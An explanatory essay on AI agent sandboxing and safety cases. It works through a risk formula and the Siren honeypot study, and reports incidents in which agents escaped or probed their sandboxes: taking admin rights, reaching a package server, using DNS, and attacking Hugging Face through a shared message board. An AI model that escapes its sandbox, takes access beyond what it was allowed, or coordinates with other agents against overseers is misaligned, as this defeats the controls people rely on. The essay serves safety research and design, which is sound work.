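For a boundary to let through a harm that it should prevent, the model has to try something harmful and the boundary has to fail. If T means that the model tries and B means that the boundary fails, then

P(harm) = P(T) × P(B | T)

The second factor is the chance that the boundary fails if the model tries to cross it. Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox in one task out of 1,000, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. Ten tasks in a million then end in an escape. Better training lowers the first factor, better engineering lowers the second, and a tenfold reduction in either cuts escapes to one in a million tasks. If the boundary permits the harmful action, as when an agent that is allowed to send email sends a false one, the second factor is 1 and safety depends entirely on the model's behaviour.

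### Why separate estimates mislead

The formula is exact but easy to misuse. A developer might measure how often the agent tries in one test and how often the sandbox fails in another, then multiply the results. Suppose 1% of tasks are very hard, and the agent gets more time for them.

| Tasks | Attempts to escape | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990,000 ordinary | 99 | 0.8% | about 1 |
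| 10,000 very hard | 900 | 20% | 180 |

The agent still tries to escape in about one task out of 1,000. If testers ordered it to try on a random sample of tasks, it would succeed about 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates predicts ten escapes per million tasks, but there are 181, because the agent makes most of its attempts on the tasks where it is most likely to succeed.

OpenAI's agents followed a similar pattern before they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as its task got harder and as it reasoned for longer. Persistence made the agents more likely to look for a way out and gave them more time to find one.

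Greater skill can also raise both factors, although its effect on the first is mixed. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. A developer who upgrades an agent therefore has to measure both factors again. If the new model tries three times as often and each attempt is five times as likely to succeed, the risk is 15 times higher, but a developer who reused the old success rate against the sandbox would expect it only to triple.

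A boundary can itself affect how often a model tries to get around it. In May 2026 an OpenAI agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its sandbox blocked the internet, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to make the package server fetch outside material. The attempt failed, but the agent would have had no reason to try if the sandbox had been looser or the task solvable.

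If a boundary is weak, training can also reinforce a model's attempts to get past it. Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular time stamp, but the site gave it no way to set one. It discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to give itself the same rights, and changed the time. The training software rewarded it for completing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such probing increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

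### Siren: what agents do when the sandbox is weak

A tester can study the first factor by deliberately weakening the boundary and watching what the model does. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) did this with Anthropic's models in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. They gave each model routine tasks in a weakened sandbox and placed something outside the sandbox that would help it finish them.

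*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers built 26 sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and combined them with different tasks and prompts to make over 1,700 scenarios. The bait was a credential, a file or a service that resembled the internet. Some prompts mentioned a deadline or the cost of failure, but none told the model that it could leave. A hardened outer sandbox isolated the experiment from real systems, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

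The four newest models (Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, and Claude Mythos 5.2) reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Misaligned use, in which a model used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of its task allowed, occurred in 25.8% of scenarios with Mythos 5, 12.7% with Mythos 5.1, and 0.6% to 1.6% with the newest models. In another escape test with over 1,800 scenarios, the rate of using outside material fell from 39% with Mythos 5 to 3.1% with Mythos 5.2.

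The large improvement is mostly in what the models do after they reach outside. An agent that opens another customer's file has already read it, even if it doesn't use the contents. For privacy, the 21% to 32% rate of reaching outside may therefore matter more than the rate of misaligned use.

Changes to the prompt and the tools had large effects:

| Change | How often models reached outside |
|---|---|
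| Removing deadlines and warnings about cost | Changed by at most 6 percentage points |
| Removing text that gave broad authority or demanded a thorough search | Fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
| Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Fell by 7 to 33 points |
| Naming the type of sandbox and stating six rules | Fell by 68% to 96% |
| Rules, reporting tool and automatic review together | Fell to between 0% and 3.7% of scenarios |

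One of the six rules required the model to stop and say so if the task needed something it had not been given. This gives an agent with an impossible task an acceptable way to finish, which OpenAI's spreadsheet agent may have lacked. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

If the 1,700 scenarios were independent, finding no misaligned use in them would put the true rate below about 0.2%, by the rule of three. But the scenarios shared 26 sandboxes, and a model that behaves well in one version of a sandbox will probably behave well in its other versions. If only the sandboxes count as independent, the model could still misbehave in up to about 11% of similar sandboxes.

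Anthropic cautions that the scenarios were deliberately tempting and that, in the main test, the models lacked the safeguards that come with released products, so the rates do not measure the risk in ordinary use. 杨 reports that Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models do better, though it suspects that training on examples of boundaries helped. Anthropic also warns that the new measures cannot replace correctly configuring and patching the sandbox.

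Test results may also be too pessimistic. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models made the right choice less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, had cheated much less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark, so a developer cannot assume that test results are always too pessimistic or always too optimistic.

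### What a hundredfold reduction is worth

OpenAI reported an even larger effect from the instructions and software around a model. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI says the rate "can" drop by more than 100x when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tooling, which suggests that the figure is a favourable case rather than an average.

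The value of such a reduction depends on how the boundary fails. In the first example, the agent makes 1,000 attempts in a million tasks, and a hundredfold reduction cuts that to ten. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one escape falls from nearly 100% to about 10%.

But suppose there is a 1% chance that the sandbox has a hole, and that every attempt would find it. The chance of at least one escape is then 1% whether the agent tries ten times or 1,000. If the hole exists, better behaviour reduces the number of escapes but does almost nothing to prevent the first one.

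Real flaws fall between these cases, because some attempts find them and others do not. Communication between agents, such as on the message board that OpenAI's agents set up, brings these flaws closer to the second case.

### Dividing the burden in a safety case

A safety case must show how much of the argument rests on each layer. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, distinguishes four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not do so with the existing safeguards around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not cause a catastrophe even though it could. The fourth kind, for much more powerful systems, relies on the advice of other AI systems that have proved credible.

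Inability and control arguments both need evidence about what happens when the model tries as hard as it can. The UK AI Security Institute built SandboxEscapeBench to provide such evidence. Its 18 scenarios test whether an agent can break out of a container through the software that manages containers, the software that runs them, or the kernel. Each container sits inside a hardened virtual machine in case the agent succeeds. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic similarly tests its own systems by telling unreleased models to escape from its virtual machines.

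A failed escape is good evidence that a sandbox is secure only if the model really tried to escape, so even an inability argument can depend on the model's behaviour. Developers can reduce this problem by training a copy of the model to escape, then testing that copy. The result also applies only to the tested configuration. OpenAI warns that several small changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap, and recommends using AI agents to attack the company's own systems continuously.

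A trustworthiness argument needs evidence of what the model does when it could cause harm and nobody has told it to. Siren provides some of this evidence. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests. The claim is only as sound as those tests. Evidence about the model's training or internal activity can strengthen the argument.

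A developer can use the formula to divide the required safety between the model's behaviour and the boundary. Suppose the developer needs the chance of a harm to be below one in a million per task, and its tests support a claim that the model attempts the harm in fewer than one task in 1,000. The developer must then show that the boundary fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of the attempts the model would actually make, which may be concentrated in long, difficult tasks. If the evidence supports only a failure rate below one in 100, the developer cannot make up the difference by asserting that the model probably attempts the harm ten times less often than the tests could establish.

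Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely less on inability and more on control and trustworthiness as models become more capable. If a model is too weak to find software flaws, the developer needs little further argument that it won't exploit them. Once the model can find flaws, the developer has to show that safeguards would stop it from exploiting them, that it would not try, or some combination of the two.

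### Which layer should come first?

People who put separation first treat training as a backup. Anthropic comes close to this view in its account of its agent products. It describes the model's defences as strong but says they "can't stand alone" because they will never work every time. Where no boundary is available, the model's behaviour has to compensate.

Trained behaviour may fail as a backup when the boundary fails. In the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed, a wrong setting gave models access to the internet, and they attacked real systems. Anthropic says the models had received their normal safety training but were running without the usual classifiers and monitoring. The training may still have limited the harm. Anthropic later assessed the actions as misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercise, did not coordinate with other agents and did not hide what they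 had done.

The case for putting alignment first is that sufficiently capable models will defeat any boundary. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a blog post from the security firm Trail of Bits. The post describes a test of GPT 5.6-Cyber against an off-the-shelf virtual machine and concludes that the machine could not contain it, because there was too much code to attack and even an ordinary feature such as a display added more.

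Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that agents kept getting out after the July incident. In September, for example, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to contact a remote chatbot. Engineers often leave DNS open because so much other software needs it.

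These examples show that common boundaries fail, but not that every boundary must fail. The Trail of Bits result is also a reason to build a virtual machine with no display and far less code. Anthropic reviewed evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models took advantage of several misconfigured settings but compromised nothing outside the sandbox. The review could have missed an escape, so it isn't proof, but its findings are hard to reconcile with the view that containment is already hopeless.

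Trained behaviour is not known to hold either. Siren cannot show that clear rules "do more than any wall", as Faisal concludes, because the researchers weakened the walls on purpose and did not compare the rules with a sound sandbox. If training is meant to be the last defence against a model that can defeat every boundary, it has to work in situations the developer has never been able to test.

OpenAI's report argues for a third approach, which uses several overlapping, independent controls against each harm and doesn't assume that any one of them is fully reliable. Making the controls independent is difficult, as it is with the hardware checks in Apple's private cloud. For the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI switched off its usual cyber safeguards and left out its product instructions and automatic review of actions, so one decision about how to run the tests removed several layers at once.

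An attack can also spread between agents in separate sandboxes. Green, quoted by Willison, likens the notes OpenAI's agents left for one another to the ingredients of a self-spreading worm. Email, Slack or shared documents could connect personal agents in the same way. A message that defeats one agent's training could then pass through a permitted channel and defeat the next agent's, even if each agent is well trained and has a sound sandbox.

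Overlapping controls are the best of the three approaches if the designer looks for such common causes. For example, a reviewer that reads only the agent's own reasoning can share the agent's mistakes. There is also a practical reason to build the boundary first, which is that engineers can close a known hole and check that it is closed. By contrast, Anthropic has made its models much better at respecting boundaries without fully knowing what caused the improvement, so it has less basis for predicting when the improvement might fail.

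### Can one strong layer excuse a weaker one?

A tight boundary can justify less supervision. Anthropic provides a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run without asking for approval before each action. If the container holds only a copy of the code and cannot reach anything else, the worst outcome is a ruined copy, so having a person read every command would add little.

Running a model in a container does not justify taking less care in training it. Code that the boundary allows out may contain a hidden fault. The same model may also run elsewhere with broader access, or in a misconfigured container. If training rewards a model for getting round restrictions in a sandbox, the habit can carry over to places where restrictions are weaker.

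The reverse argument, that a well-behaved model can have a looser boundary, already influences what companies do. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. Training and other safeguards have made a failure less likely, while the damage a failure could do has grown. Anthropic still decided against releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the possible damage was too great, although it expects to release models of similar ability once defenders have strengthened critical systems.

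To judge such a trade, the developer has to include the damage D that a failure would cause:

expected damage = P(T) × P(B | T) × D

In Siren, misaligned use was at least about eight times rarer with Mythos 5.2 than with Mythos 5.1. If a company saw the same improvement in its own work and responded by giving the new model credentials that could do eight times as much damage, the expected damage could be as high as before. The agent would be more useful, but a single failure would be eight times as bad.
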